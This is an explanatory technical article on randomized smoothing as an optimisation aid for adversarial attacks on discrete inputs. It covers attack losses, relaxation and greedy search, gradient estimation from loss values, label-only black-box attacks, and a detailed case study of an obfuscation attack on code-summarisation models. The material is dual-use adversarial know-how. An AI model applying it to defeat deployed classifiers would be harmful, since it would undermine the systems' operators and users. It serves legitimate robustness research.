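# Randomized smoothing of attack losses over discrete inputs

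## Why attacks on text, code and graphs are hard to optimise

Randomized smoothing of an attack loss is a search technique from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models. Someone testing a model's robustness looks for a small change to an input that makes the model err, guided by an attack loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the wanted error. Smoothing replaces this loss with its average over random variations of the input, because the average is often easier to minimise. The technique is most useful for inputs built from separate items, such as the words of a text, the variable names of a program or the edges of a graph. Randomized smoothing is also the name of a defence that averages a model's predictions under noise to prove them stable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts it among the most promising defences.

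### Adversarial examples and attack losses

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a classifier *h* that correctly labels an input *x* as *y*. An input *x′* is adversarial if *h*(*x′*) ≠ *y* although a person could hardly tell *x′* from *x*. Researchers had fooled spam filters this way by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed that gradient methods can find such inputs for neural networks. The method is simple for images. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the result to the permitted range, and repeats.

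How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. According to NIST, the main reason to study this setting is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send queries. Some black-box systems return confidence scores; others return only the predicted label, a setting called decision-based or hard-label. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

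The attack loss itself is a design choice. A common one is the margin loss,

$$\ell(x') = \max\bigl(Z_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x') + \kappa,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $Z_j$ is the model's raw score for label *j* and κ is a safety margin. If the correct label scores 4.0, its nearest rival 3.2, and κ is 0, the loss is 0.8, and it reaches 0 once the rival draws level. Many attacks on text minimise the negative cross-entropy instead, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, object that the value of this loss hardly shows whether an attack has succeeded. On graphs the choice has a measurable cost. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, compared several losses in attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph partly by their connections. Cross-entropy used the attack's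 budget poorly, and they put this down to its continuing to reward changes around nodes that the model already misclassified.

### Sites, replacements and a budget

An attack on a program or a sentence involves two decisions: which places to change, and what to put there. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, call the places sites and write both decisions as vectors of zeros and ones. For each site *i*, the variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker changes the site and 0 otherwise. A second variable, $u_i$, records the chosen replacement. With *B* for the largest permitted number of changes, the problem reads

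$$\min_{z,u}\; \ell(x') \quad \text{where} \quad x'_i = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i u_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le B.$$

Hou and colleagues use the same formulation for text, with a short list of candidate words at each position. Attacks on graphs need no variable for the replacement, because the only possible change to an edge is to remove it if it is present or add it if it is absent. The attacker only picks which edges to flip, and the budget is usually a small percentage of the existing edges.

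The formula treats $x_i$ and $u_i$ as one-hot vectors. In a vocabulary of three names, *count*, *total* and *index*, the one-hot vector for *total* is (0, 1, 0). A neural network first multiplies this vector by a table of learned numbers, which picks out one row, the embedding of *total*. The embedding is a list of real numbers, and the rest of the network's computation is as differentiable as it would be for an image. The same multiplication also works for vectors that are not one-hot. As Guo and colleagues point out, the vector (0, 0.6, 0.4) has an embedding too, a mixture of 60 per cent *total* and 40 per cent *index*. The network can compute a loss for this mixture, even though it is not a name that a program could contain.

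Trying every combination of changes is impractical. With 20 sites, 50 possible replacements at each and a budget of five changes, there are nearly five trillion ways to use the full budget. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof covers even some convex classifiers, which are easy to optimise when the inputs are continuous. However, it concerns the worst case, so some methods may still do well on the models people actually attack.

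### Three obstacles behind one word

Papers often explain the difficulty by calling text or graphs "non-differentiable". The word covers three separate problems, and smoothing does something different about each.

One difficulty is that the permitted inputs are isolated points. The network may be differentiable in the space between them, but an attacker who takes a small step from a one-hot vector such as (0, 1, 0) arrives at a mixture that is not a token. Smoothing deals with this by giving every option a probability and minimising the expected loss. The probabilities can change continuously, while every input drawn from them is a genuine text or graph. Guo and colleagues used this idea in their attack, which searches for a distribution over texts, whereas earlier methods searched for a single text. Adding continuous noise to a fractional input changes the loss between the permitted points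 but still leaves the attacker with an input that is not permitted.

A loss can also be a step function, even when the inputs are continuous. If the attacker sees only the predicted label, the loss has one value while the label is correct and another once it is wrong. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) describes the resulting loss as discontinuous, and *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) likens it to the Heaviside function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The gradient is zero away from the jump. A step loss also hinders search methods that need no gradient. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that when the target is a single node and the loss is its accuracy, 0 or 1, their evolutionary search is practically equivalent to random guessing, because all failed attempts score the same. They switched to a margin-type loss for that case. Another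 option is to average the loss over random inputs. The average of a 0-or-1 loss is the probability that the model still answers correctly, which changes gradually as the distribution shifts towards the region of errors. However, the attacker has to estimate this average from samples, and the estimate stays flat unless some of them fall in that region.

The remaining obstacle is that the loss can have a gradient that looks useful but mispredicts the effect of long steps. Replacing a word or adding an edge is a jump of fixed length, but a gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization* gives two reasons why this approximation fails for words: common network components put kinks in the loss, and the embeddings of two synonyms may lie far apart. For graphs, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in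 Gray-box Attacks?*, point out that earlier attacks treated the gradient as constant while an edge goes from 0 to 1, although it varies. They instead compute the gradient at several intermediate values of the edge and average the results. With everything else fixed, the exact average equals the quantity the attacker wants, which is the loss with the edge minus the loss without it.

Smoothing extends this from one edge to a whole neighbourhood. Averaging cancels bumps that are narrow compared with the noise, so the gradient of the averaged loss follows the broader trend. Whether that trend leads to a good attack depends on the loss.

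Which of these obstacles arise depends on the attack. In a white-box attack on text, the network is differentiable, but the inputs are discrete and the gradients are unreliable. In a label-only attack on images, the inputs are continuous, but the loss is a step function. A label-only attack on a text classifier involves both discrete inputs and a step-function loss.

### Relaxation, rounding and greedy search

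Attackers usually restore gradients by relaxation, which lets each 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. In the formulation above, $z_i$ becomes a fraction and $u_i$ becomes a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. Gradient descent then works almost as it does on images, with a correction after each step to keep the variables within their limits.

The optimiser generally returns fractional values, which the attacker must round. Suppose that four sites end with the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the budget is two sites. Thresholding keeps the two largest. Sampling, which Srikant and colleagues use, treats the values as probabilities, so it selects the first site nine times out of ten and the third four times out of ten. If a draw exceeds the budget, the attacker can draw again. Neither method ensures that the rounded input has a loss near that of the fractional one,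 because the optimiser may have found a low loss at a fractional point with no good discrete point nearby. Hou and colleagues therefore compute the attack loss on the rounded input during optimisation.

Greedy search avoids fractions. The attacker tries every permitted single change, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats until the budget runs out or no single change helps. In the example of 20 sites and 50 replacements for each, this takes 1,000 evaluations per round, and at most 5,000 for five changes. Hou and colleagues describe greedy search as widely used for text, where most variants first rank the words by their influence on the prediction.

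With white-box access, an attack can use the gradient to reduce the computation in each round. HotFlip (2018) uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors to estimate the effect of each substitution. Later methods use such estimates only to shortlist substitutions. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language-model robustness, the attack takes the 50 tokens with the best estimates at a position and computes the true loss for each. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known attack on language models, as using gradients to propose candidates at every position, then evaluating a random batch of them directly to choose a swap.

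*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model, compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the swaps that actually lowered the loss. The top-ranked tokens supplied a disproportionate share of the improvements, but over the middle ranks the improvements were spread almost evenly. The gradient therefore gives some information about which swaps will help, but a shortlist built from it still leaves out many good ones.

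Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible benefit if the benefit of changes is submodular, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than before them. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization* proves that this condition holds for two simplified kinds of text classifier, but there are reasons to doubt that it holds for language more generally. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which score words one at a time miss groups of words that matter jointly. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) objects that greedy attacks choose changes one position at a time and never revisit them, so they can miss some solutions.

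### The k-switch example

A small artificial problem isolates this weakness. It has *k* switches, each off or on, and a loss equal to 2 plus the number of switches that are on, except that the loss is 0 when all of them are on. For *k* = 2 there are four cases:

| Switch A | Switch B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 |
| on | off | 3 |
| off | on | 3 |
| on | on | 0 |

Greedy search starts from "all off", where the loss is 2. Turning on either switch alone raises the loss to 3, so the search stops, even though turning on both would lower it to 0. The 63 per cent guarantee does not apply, because the second switch lowers the loss only if the first is already on.

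A greedy search forced to use its whole budget, even when the loss rises, would succeed here, but only because there is nothing else to change. If there were also a few dummy switches that left the loss at 2, the search would choose those first. Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, and annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, can both cross the barrier when *k* is 2. But the barrier grows with *k*. With ten switches, the loss climbs from 2 to 11 before it drops to 0, and only one of the 1,024 settings is the solution.

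The same interaction occurs in graph attacks, in milder form. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled pairs of edges that share a node in CoraML, a citation network. For each node, they found several pairs whose combined effect on the loss was in the opposite direction to their separate effects. They also compared their evolutionary search with PRBCD, a leading attack that relaxes the edges to continuous values and follows gradients. In attacks on a single node's prediction, PRBCD did better when the attacks could change only one edge and worse when they could change two or more. With up to ten edges, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the evolutionary search failed on 2.

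Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this pattern to interactions between edges. The result for single edges supports this explanation, because PRBCD should have lost there too if its main problem were misjudging individual flips. But the two methods differ in more than how they handle interactions, since PRBCD must also turn fractions back into edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also say that a greedy approach can find the best solution for budgets of up to two. The table above is a counterexample, so the claim can hold only for graphs in which no pair of edges behaves like the two switches.

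## Smoothing a loss by adding continuous noise

The simplest form of smoothing applies to inputs that are lists of real numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fractional variables of a relaxed attack on text. The attacker adds random noise to the input and minimises the average loss. For an attack loss *f*, the averaged loss is

$$f_u(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + uZ)\bigr],$$

where *Z* is a random vector with mean zero and the number *u* > 0 sets the noise radius. (These symbols have nothing to do with the replacements $u_i$ and model scores $Z_j$ of the previous section.) Mathematicians call this operation a convolution of *f* with the density of the noise. It replaces the loss at each point by a weighted average of the losses around that point.

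To see why the average is smoother than *f*, suppose that *x* is a single number and *Z* is uniform on [−1, 1]. Then $f_u(x)$ is the average of *f* over a window from *x* − *u* to *x* + *u*. If *x* moves by a tiny amount, the window loses a thin strip at one end and gains a thin strip at the other, and everything in between stays in the average. So $f_u$ changes only slightly, even if *f* jumps somewhere inside the window. Algebra gives the same answer. With $p_u$ for the density of the noise *uZ*, a change of variables gives

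$$f_u(x) = \int f(y)\, p_u(y - x)\, dy.$$

Now *x* appears only inside the density. If the density is differentiable, we can find the slope of $f_u$ by differentiating the density, so *f* doesn't need to be differentiable. Yu (2020) shows in the lecture notes *Randomized smoothing* that the averaged function is at least one degree smoother than the original.

Noise also shrinks short waves more than long ones. If *f* contains a wave of length λ, Gaussian noise with standard deviation *u* multiplies its height by exp(−2π²*u*²/λ²). A wave ten times as long as *u* keeps 82 per cent of its height, while one twice as long keeps less than 1 per cent.

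### The absolute value and the step

The absolute value |*t*| has a kink at its minimum. Averaging it over the window from *t* − *u* to *t* + *u* gives

$$f_u(t) = \frac{1}{2u}\int_{t-u}^{t+u} |s|\, ds = \frac{t^2 + u^2}{2u} \qquad \text{for } |t| \le u,$$

and $f_u(t) = |t|$ outside that range. Noise has turned the kink into a parabola. The price is an error in the loss, which is largest at the minimum, where the average is *u*/2 and the true value is 0.

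The parabola is easier to descend. The slope of |*t*| is 1 or −1 everywhere away from 0, so gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.1, started at 0.05, alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Inside the window, the averaged loss has slope *t*/*u*, which shrinks as *t* approaches the minimum, and a step size of *u* takes any point there to exactly 0 in one step.

The minimum stayed in place in this example only because the function is symmetric. Suppose instead that the loss is −*t* to the left of zero and 3*t* to the right. The averaged loss is lowest where a quarter of the noisy points fall on the steep side, which is at *t* = −*u*/2. Smoothing has moved the minimum away from the steeper side, to a point where the true loss is *u*/2 instead of 0.

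For the step, let the loss be 1 while the model is correct, at *t* < 0, and 0 once it errs. The averaged loss is the probability that a noisy input still leaves the model correct:

$$f_u(t) = \frac{u - t}{2u} \qquad \text{for } |t| \le u.$$

The jump has become a ramp that falls with slope 1/(2*u*). Inside the ramp, an attacker can now tell which direction leads to the error. Beyond a distance *u* from the jump, the averaged loss is as flat as before. The averaged loss is also not differentiable at the two ends of the ramp, where it has corners. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, where they note that uniform noise may fail to make a discontinuous function differentiable. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it smooths the jump without leaving corners.

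As *u* shrinks, the gap between $f_u$ and *f* shrinks everywhere for the absolute value, but for the step it stays at about one half next to the jump, and only the region with that gap gets narrower.

### Guarantees for convex losses

Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, built a convergence theorem on this trade-off. They assume that *f* is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is a global one. They also assume that *f* is Lipschitz with constant $L_0$: moving the input by a distance *r* changes the loss by at most $L_0 r$. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius *u* in *d* dimensions, they use two bounds due largely to Yousefian, Nedić and Shanbhag:

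$$f(x) \le f_u(x) \le f(x) + L_0 u, \qquad \|\nabla f_u(x) - \nabla f_u(y)\| \le \frac{L_0\sqrt{d}}{u}\,\|x - y\|.$$

The bound on the left limits the error from smoothing, which implies that the lowest point of $f_u$ has a true loss within $L_0 u$ of the best possible. The bound on the right limits how fast the gradient can change, and so how small the optimiser's steps must be. For the absolute value, *d* = 1 and $L_0$ = 1, the error is *u*/2 and the slope changes at rate 1/*u*, which is consistent with both bounds.

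The factor √*d* arises because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small shift of the ball replaces a larger share of the points in the average. In the earlier example of 20 sites with 50 replacements each, the relaxed problem has 1,020 variables, and √*d* is about 32. Gaussian noise moves this factor from the gradient bound to the error bound, so the error bound becomes $L_0 u\sqrt{d}$ and the gradient bound becomes $L_0/u$. Duchi and colleagues prove that, for either kind of noise and any radius, the product of the error and the gradient constant is at least a fixed multiple of $L_0^2\sqrt{d}$ for some convex functions.

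Their algorithm draws *m* noise vectors at each iteration, computes a gradient of the original loss at each of the *m* noisy points, and averages these gradients. It passes the average to an accelerated gradient method, which combines information from earlier steps to converge faster but needs a smooth function to do so. After *T* iterations, and leaving out an optional penalty term, the result satisfies

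$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_T)] - f(x^*) \;\le\; \frac{10\,L_0 R\, d^{1/4}}{T} + \frac{5\,L_0 R}{\sqrt{Tm}}.$$

Here $x_T$ is the point the algorithm has reached, $x^*$ is the best permitted point, and the expectation is over all the random draws. *R* is, up to a constant factor, the distance the search may have to cover from its starting point. For this noise, $L_0$ also bounds the root-mean-square size of the sampled gradients.

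The term with $d^{1/4}$ comes from smoothing. One part of it falls as the noise grows, because the gradient of the averaged loss changes more slowly, and the other part rises, because the averaged loss differs more from the true one. With $u = R\,d^{1/4}$, the two parts are 6 and 4 times $L_0 R\,d^{1/4}/T$, which gives the 10 in the formula. The term with *m* comes from sampling. Averaging *m* gradients divides their variance by *m* but does not reduce the smoothing term. For $L_0$ = *R* = 1, 1,020 variables and 1,000 iterations, the smoothing term is 0.057. The sampling term is 0.158 with one gradient per iteration, 0.050 with ten and 0.016 with a hundred.

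The noise radius starts at $Rd^{1/4}$ and shrinks to at most 2/(*t* + 2) times that value by iteration *t*. With 1,020 variables, it starts at 5.7*R*, wider than the region to search, and is at most 0.11*R* after 100 iterations. The wide noise allows long steps early on, and shrinking it brings the averaged loss closer to the true one. A fixed radius would leave an error of up to $L_0 u$ however long the algorithm ran. If the number of iterations *T* is known in advance, the algorithm can instead hold the radius fixed at a value proportional to 1/*T* and get essentially the same guarantee.

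Smoothing reduces the number of successive updates, which helps when gradient queries can run in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total number of gradients required in the worst case. The sampling term depends on the product *Tm* and matches a known lower bound for any method that makes *Tm* gradient queries. In a robust regression problem with 1,600 variables, Duchi and colleagues needed 1,610 iterations on average with one gradient each, 449 with five and 252 with twenty. They still needed 191 iterations with a hundred gradients each, and 164 with ten thousand. Going from one gradient to twenty cut the number of updates by a factor of six but tripled the total number of gradients.

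They also asked whether the noise is needed, or whether averaging *m* gradients at the same point would do as well. On one test problem, the smoothed method needed far fewer iterations as *m* grew, even though they had picked the best of several step-size schedules for the unsmoothed method. But the unsmoothed method was also unaccelerated, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from that of acceleration. They left open whether the noise is needed in general.

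### What carries over to neural networks

Attack losses on neural networks are not convex, and the theorem fails for them. Its proof relies on the average never rising as the noise shrinks, which is true for a convex loss. Where a loss curves downwards, the average lies below the loss and rises as the noise shrinks. More importantly, a non-convex loss can have many local minima, and so can its smoothed version.

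*Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Lin, Zheng and Jordan, 2022) shows that the smoothing bounds hold for any Lipschitz function, convex or not: the averaged loss stays within $L_0 u$ of the original, and the Lipschitz constant of its gradient is at most a fixed multiple of $L_0\sqrt{d}/u$. But the convergence guarantee is much weaker. The method finds a point where some weighted average of gradients, taken from within a distance δ, has length at most ε. Even the top of a ridge can pass this test. At the peak of −|*t*|, for example, the slopes on either side are 1 and −1, which average to zero. The number of loss evaluations needed grows as $d^{3/2}\delta^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. An attacker who reaches such a point knows only that the nearby slopes roughly cancel, and the model may still be answering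 correctly there.

*Deterministic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) proves that no deterministic smoothing method with only black-box access can match randomized smoothing with complexity independent of the dimension. The paper also gives a deterministic alternative for when there is white-box access to a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through.

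The practical reason to add noise to a non-convex loss is therefore that it changes the loss's shape. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied simulated physical systems whose cost functions contain jumps and flat stretches. Noise smoothed away small local minima and gave the flat stretches a slope. It also favoured solutions that remain good when the input shifts slightly.

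For an attacker, that preference can be a drawback. Suppose the loss is 0 on a single adversarial interval of width 0.1, 0.8 on a wide plateau, and 1 everywhere else. With uniform noise of radius 1, the averaged loss is at best 0.95 around the adversarial interval and 0.8 in the middle of the plateau, so minimizing it leads to the plateau, where the attack fails. With a radius of 0.05, the averaged loss reaches 0 in the adversarial interval, but a search that narrows its noise gradually may have settled on the plateau by then.

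### Averaging gradients and averaging loss values

The algorithm of Duchi and colleagues estimates the gradient of $f_u$ by averaging gradients of *f* at noisy points. For the absolute value, each sampled slope is 1 or −1, depending on which side of zero the noisy point falls, and the expected slope is *t*/*u*, the exact derivative of the parabola. A noisy point almost never lands on a kink, so kinks don't affect the average. The estimate is correct on average for any Lipschitz loss.

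Averaging sampled gradients fails completely on a step function. A noisy point almost never lands exactly on the jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, although the averaged loss has slope −1/(2*u*). The attacker can't detect the error from the spread of the sampled gradients because, as Suh and colleagues note, they are all identical.

The loss values still contain the information. For uniform noise in one dimension, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

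$$f_u'(t) = \frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{1}{2u}\int_{t-u}^{t+u} f(s)\,ds = \frac{f(t+u) - f(t-u)}{2u}.$$

If the jump lies inside the window, the loss is 0 at the right end and 1 at the left end, so the difference divided by the window's width is −1/(2*u*), the slope of the ramp. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) extends this to *d* dimensions. The attacker draws a random direction *v* of length 1, evaluates the loss at *x* + *uv*, and multiplies *v* by *d*/*u* times that loss. The expected result is the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average of the loss over the ball of radius *u* around *x*.

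Gaussian noise gives a similar formula. The density of *y* = *x* + *uZ* is proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *x*‖²/(2*u*²)). Differentiating it with respect to *x* multiplies it by (*y* − *x*)/*u*², which equals *Z*/*u*. Putting this into the integral for $f_u$ gives

$$\nabla f_u(x) = \frac{1}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + uZ)\,Z\bigr].$$

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) stresses that the averaged loss is differentiable even when the original is not. To estimate the gradient, the attacker weights each noise vector by the loss it produced and takes the average. Directions that raise the loss get large weights, and the search moves the opposite way. For the step, the formula gives a slope of −0.40/*u* at the jump. The same derivation fails for uniform noise, whose density is constant inside the ball and drops to zero at the edge, so the method of Flaxman and colleagues samples the ball's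 surface.

Steep but continuous losses cause a subtler problem. If the loss drops from 1 to 0 over a width of 0.001 instead of jumping, and the noise is uniform with radius 1, averaging gradients is correct in expectation. But a noisy point lands on the drop only about once in 2,000 draws. With 100 samples, the estimate is exactly zero about 95 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining estimates are −10, twenty times the true slope of −0.5. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because a correct estimator looks biased in samples of practical size. The loss of a very confident classifier could behave the same way if its output probability is near 1 over a wide region and falls within a narrow band.

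It is less clear how often this matters. Suh and colleagues proposed mixing both estimators and giving averaged gradients less weight where they disagree strongly with the estimate from loss values. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) re-examined that work in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and got strong results on standard robotics tasks by weighting each estimator according to its measured variance, without checking for jumps. They concluded that empirical bias played a minimal role in those tasks. A loss built from predicted labels differs from the losses in those tasks because its gradient is zero at almost every point.

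### The price of using only loss values

Gradient estimates computed from loss values are noisy. If the loss never exceeds *B* in absolute value, the variance of an average over *N* Gaussian samples is at most $B^2 d/(N u^2)$, a special case of a bound by Suh and colleagues. This bound grows with the number of variables, *d*, but does not depend on how steep the loss is, which is why the method can handle jumps. For example, suppose the loss is a step function along one of 1,020 dimensions, with *u* = 0.5 and the current point exactly at the jump. The gradient of the smoothed loss then has length 0.8, while the typical error of an estimate from 1,000 samples has length 1.4.

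Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces this error. It does not change the expected estimate, because *Z* averages to zero. Petersen and colleagues illustrate the gain with a large constant loss, where the subtraction changes the estimate from a large multiple of the random average of the noise vectors to exactly zero. In the step example, subtracting one half lowers the typical error from 1.4 to 1.0. The usual choice is the loss at the current point, *f*(*x*), but at a jump that value is 0 or 1 and does not help. Petersen and colleagues found that the mean loss of the other samples works better there.

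Yu calculates that, for convex Lipschitz losses, a basic version of the method needs about *d*² times as many steps as one that uses gradients, where *d* is the number of variables. More refined methods reduce the factor to *d*, which Lin and colleagues report is the best possible. With 1,020 variables, even these methods need about a thousand times as many steps. Yu advises using such methods "only if you have to".

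An attacker who sees only labels does have to smooth the loss, and needs some noisy samples to cross the decision boundary. If the boundary is five standard deviations away, only about one Gaussian sample in 3.5 million crosses it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary itself, where noisy inputs fall on both sides. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* instead searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original input. The distance to the boundary usually changes continuously with the direction, and the attacker can measure it with label queries alone.

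### Noise around a fractional input

Srikant and colleagues add continuous noise to the relaxed variables in their attack on code models. The averaged loss in such an attack depends on the network's outputs at fractional points, and those outputs can be misleading in a way that noise does not correct.

Suppose that a single switch gives a loss of 1 when off and 0 when on, and that for a fractional setting *z* the network's loss happens to be 1 + 2*z* − 3*z*². This formula agrees with the true loss at 0 and at 1, but it rises before it falls. Gradient descent that starts from "off" finds a slope of 2 and stays put. With uniform noise of radius *u*, and if the formula also holds slightly outside the interval from 0 to 1, the averaged loss is

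$$f_u(z) = 1 + 2z - 3z^2 - u^2.$$

The noise lowers the whole curve by *u*² without changing its slope, so the search stays at "off" whatever the radius. If the attacker instead turns the switch fully on with probability *p* and leaves it off otherwise, the expected loss is 1 − *p*, which falls steadily as *p* rises from 0 (off) to 1 (on).

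## The 2021 attack on code models that used smoothing

In 2021, Srikant and colleagues added this kind of noise to an attack on neural networks that read computer programs. They tested it on program summarisation, in which a model reads a function's body and predicts its name. The attacker edits the program so that the model predicts a wrong name.

An edited program must still behave as it did before, so the attack used edits from code obfuscation, which makes programs hard to read without changing their behaviour. It used six kinds: renaming local variables, renaming function parameters, renaming object fields, replacing True and False with equivalent comparisons, inserting print statements, and inserting dead code, which has no effect on the rest of the program. Print statements meet the requirement least well because they change what the program displays.

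### Choosing sites and names together

Srikant and colleagues set out to beat an attack that Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. That attack picks the kinds of edit and their sites at random, and uses gradients only to choose the new names. Srikant and colleagues optimised the sites as well. In the notation introduced earlier, the edited program is *P*′ = (1 − *z*)·*P* + *z*·*u*, where *P* is the original program, *z* marks the sites to change and *u* holds the replacements.

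Their example is a short function with two variables, *b* and *r*. It has five sites: the two names, and three gaps between lines where a print statement could go. The variable *b* occurs twice, so selecting it sets *z* to 1 in both places. (Read literally, the limit on the sum of *z* would count this renaming as two changes, but the reported budgets count sites.)

After relaxing *z* and *u* to fractions, they apply projected gradient descent. Each iteration moves the variables a short way against the gradient and then replaces the result with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Suppose a step leaves the weights of three candidate names at 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.2 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If four site variables stand at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 and the budget is two, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each, so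 that they sum to 2. Srikant and colleagues prove that the two projections can run separately, and that each needs only a one-dimensional search for the number to subtract. (Their appendix prints the two formulas with the labels *z* and *u* the wrong way round.)

The harder problem is that *z* and *u* are multiplied together. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at position *i*, the chain rule gives

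$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = z_i\, g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = (u_i - P_i)\cdot g_i.$$

The replacement at a site with $z_i$ near 0 therefore hardly changes. A good site can also look useless while its current replacement is poor.

They tried two ways of handling this. Joint optimisation updates *z* and *u* in the same step, but they found that it tends to get stuck in poor local minima. Alternating optimisation first improves *z* with *u* fixed, then improves *u* with the new *z*. Each alternating iteration takes about twice as much computation, but with five sites, alternating optimisation levelled off after three iterations, while joint optimisation needed nearly ten and ended with a lower success rate.

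To get back to a real program, they use the sampling method described earlier, for the names as well as the sites.

### The smoothing step

When Srikant and colleagues plotted the loss around a sample program, the surface was rough. They replaced the loss with

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(z + \mu\xi,\; u + \mu\tau)\bigr],$$

where ξ and τ are random vectors drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1. The noise radius is now μ, since *u* stands for the replacements, and they set it to 0.01. Their justification is the convolution argument of the previous section, and they cite Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright for the technique. It has the practical attraction of working with any loss, model or optimiser.

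They estimate the average from ten noisy samples. They found that noise on *u* accounted for most of the benefit, so in the experiments they added no noise to *z*, to save time. As a result, a site that the attack has not yet selected receives almost no noise, because the formula for *P*′ multiplies the noise on $u_i$ by $z_i$.

### Success rates with and without smoothing

The target was a seq2seq model, a network that reads one sequence of tokens and writes another. Srikant and colleagues attacked it on 2,800 Python programs and a version for Java on 2,300 programs. They ran the alternating method for three iterations and the joint method for ten. The attack success rate is the share of tokens in the function names that the model predicted correctly for the original program and incorrectly for the edited one, in per cent:

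| Programs and budget | Earlier attack | Alternating | Alternating, smoothed | Joint | Joint, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, one site | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 | 23.32 | 23.95 |
| Python, five sites | 37.50 | 43.53 | 51.68 | 41.95 | 48.70 |
| Java, one site | 22.93 | 25.95 | 29.08 | 23.26 | 26.71 |
| Java, five sites | 33.16 | 33.41 | 40.53 | 33.65 | 38.30 |

Smoothing raised the success rate in all eight comparisons. If each program counts as an independent trial, a success rate of 23 per cent on 2,800 programs has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Most of the gains are much larger than that. The exception is the joint method on Python with one site, where smoothing added 0.63 points.

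The tests used only programs whose names the model had predicted perfectly. These were a select group, since the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 34 out of 100 on the whole Python dataset. The edits caused no errors when both sites and replacements were chosen at random, so the attack needed some optimisation to work.

The paper's abstract advertises a 52 per cent improvement over the earlier attack. That figure compares 30.25 with 19.87, the best result for one site in Python, and it combines two changes. Optimising the sites with the alternating method added 3.29 points, and smoothing added another 7.09. Relative to the same method without noise, smoothing therefore improved the success rate by 31 per cent. The same calculation for the other rows gives:

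| Programs and budget | Combined gain over the earlier attack | Gain from smoothing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Python, one site | 52% | 31% |
| Python, five sites | 38% | 19% |
| Java, one site | 27% | 12% |
| Java, five sites | 22% | 21% |

In the last row, optimising the sites contributed a quarter of a point and smoothing contributed 7.12 points. These contributions might differ if smoothing were applied first, but no experiment applied smoothing to randomly chosen sites.

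Smoothing also improved the alternating method in two variants of the Python experiment. In the variant without print statements, it added 6 points with one site and 9 with five. When Srikant and colleagues trained the model on programs with masked variable and parameter names, smoothing added 5 points with one site and 11 with five.

### How far the noise reaches

It is hard to explain these gains with noise this small. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, so each site has 10,000 weights. A random vector from a ball of radius 0.01 has a length close to 0.01, so it typically changes each weight by about 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001. Swapping one token for another changes one weight from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The noise therefore distorts the current fractional program slightly but doesn't turn it into a different program.

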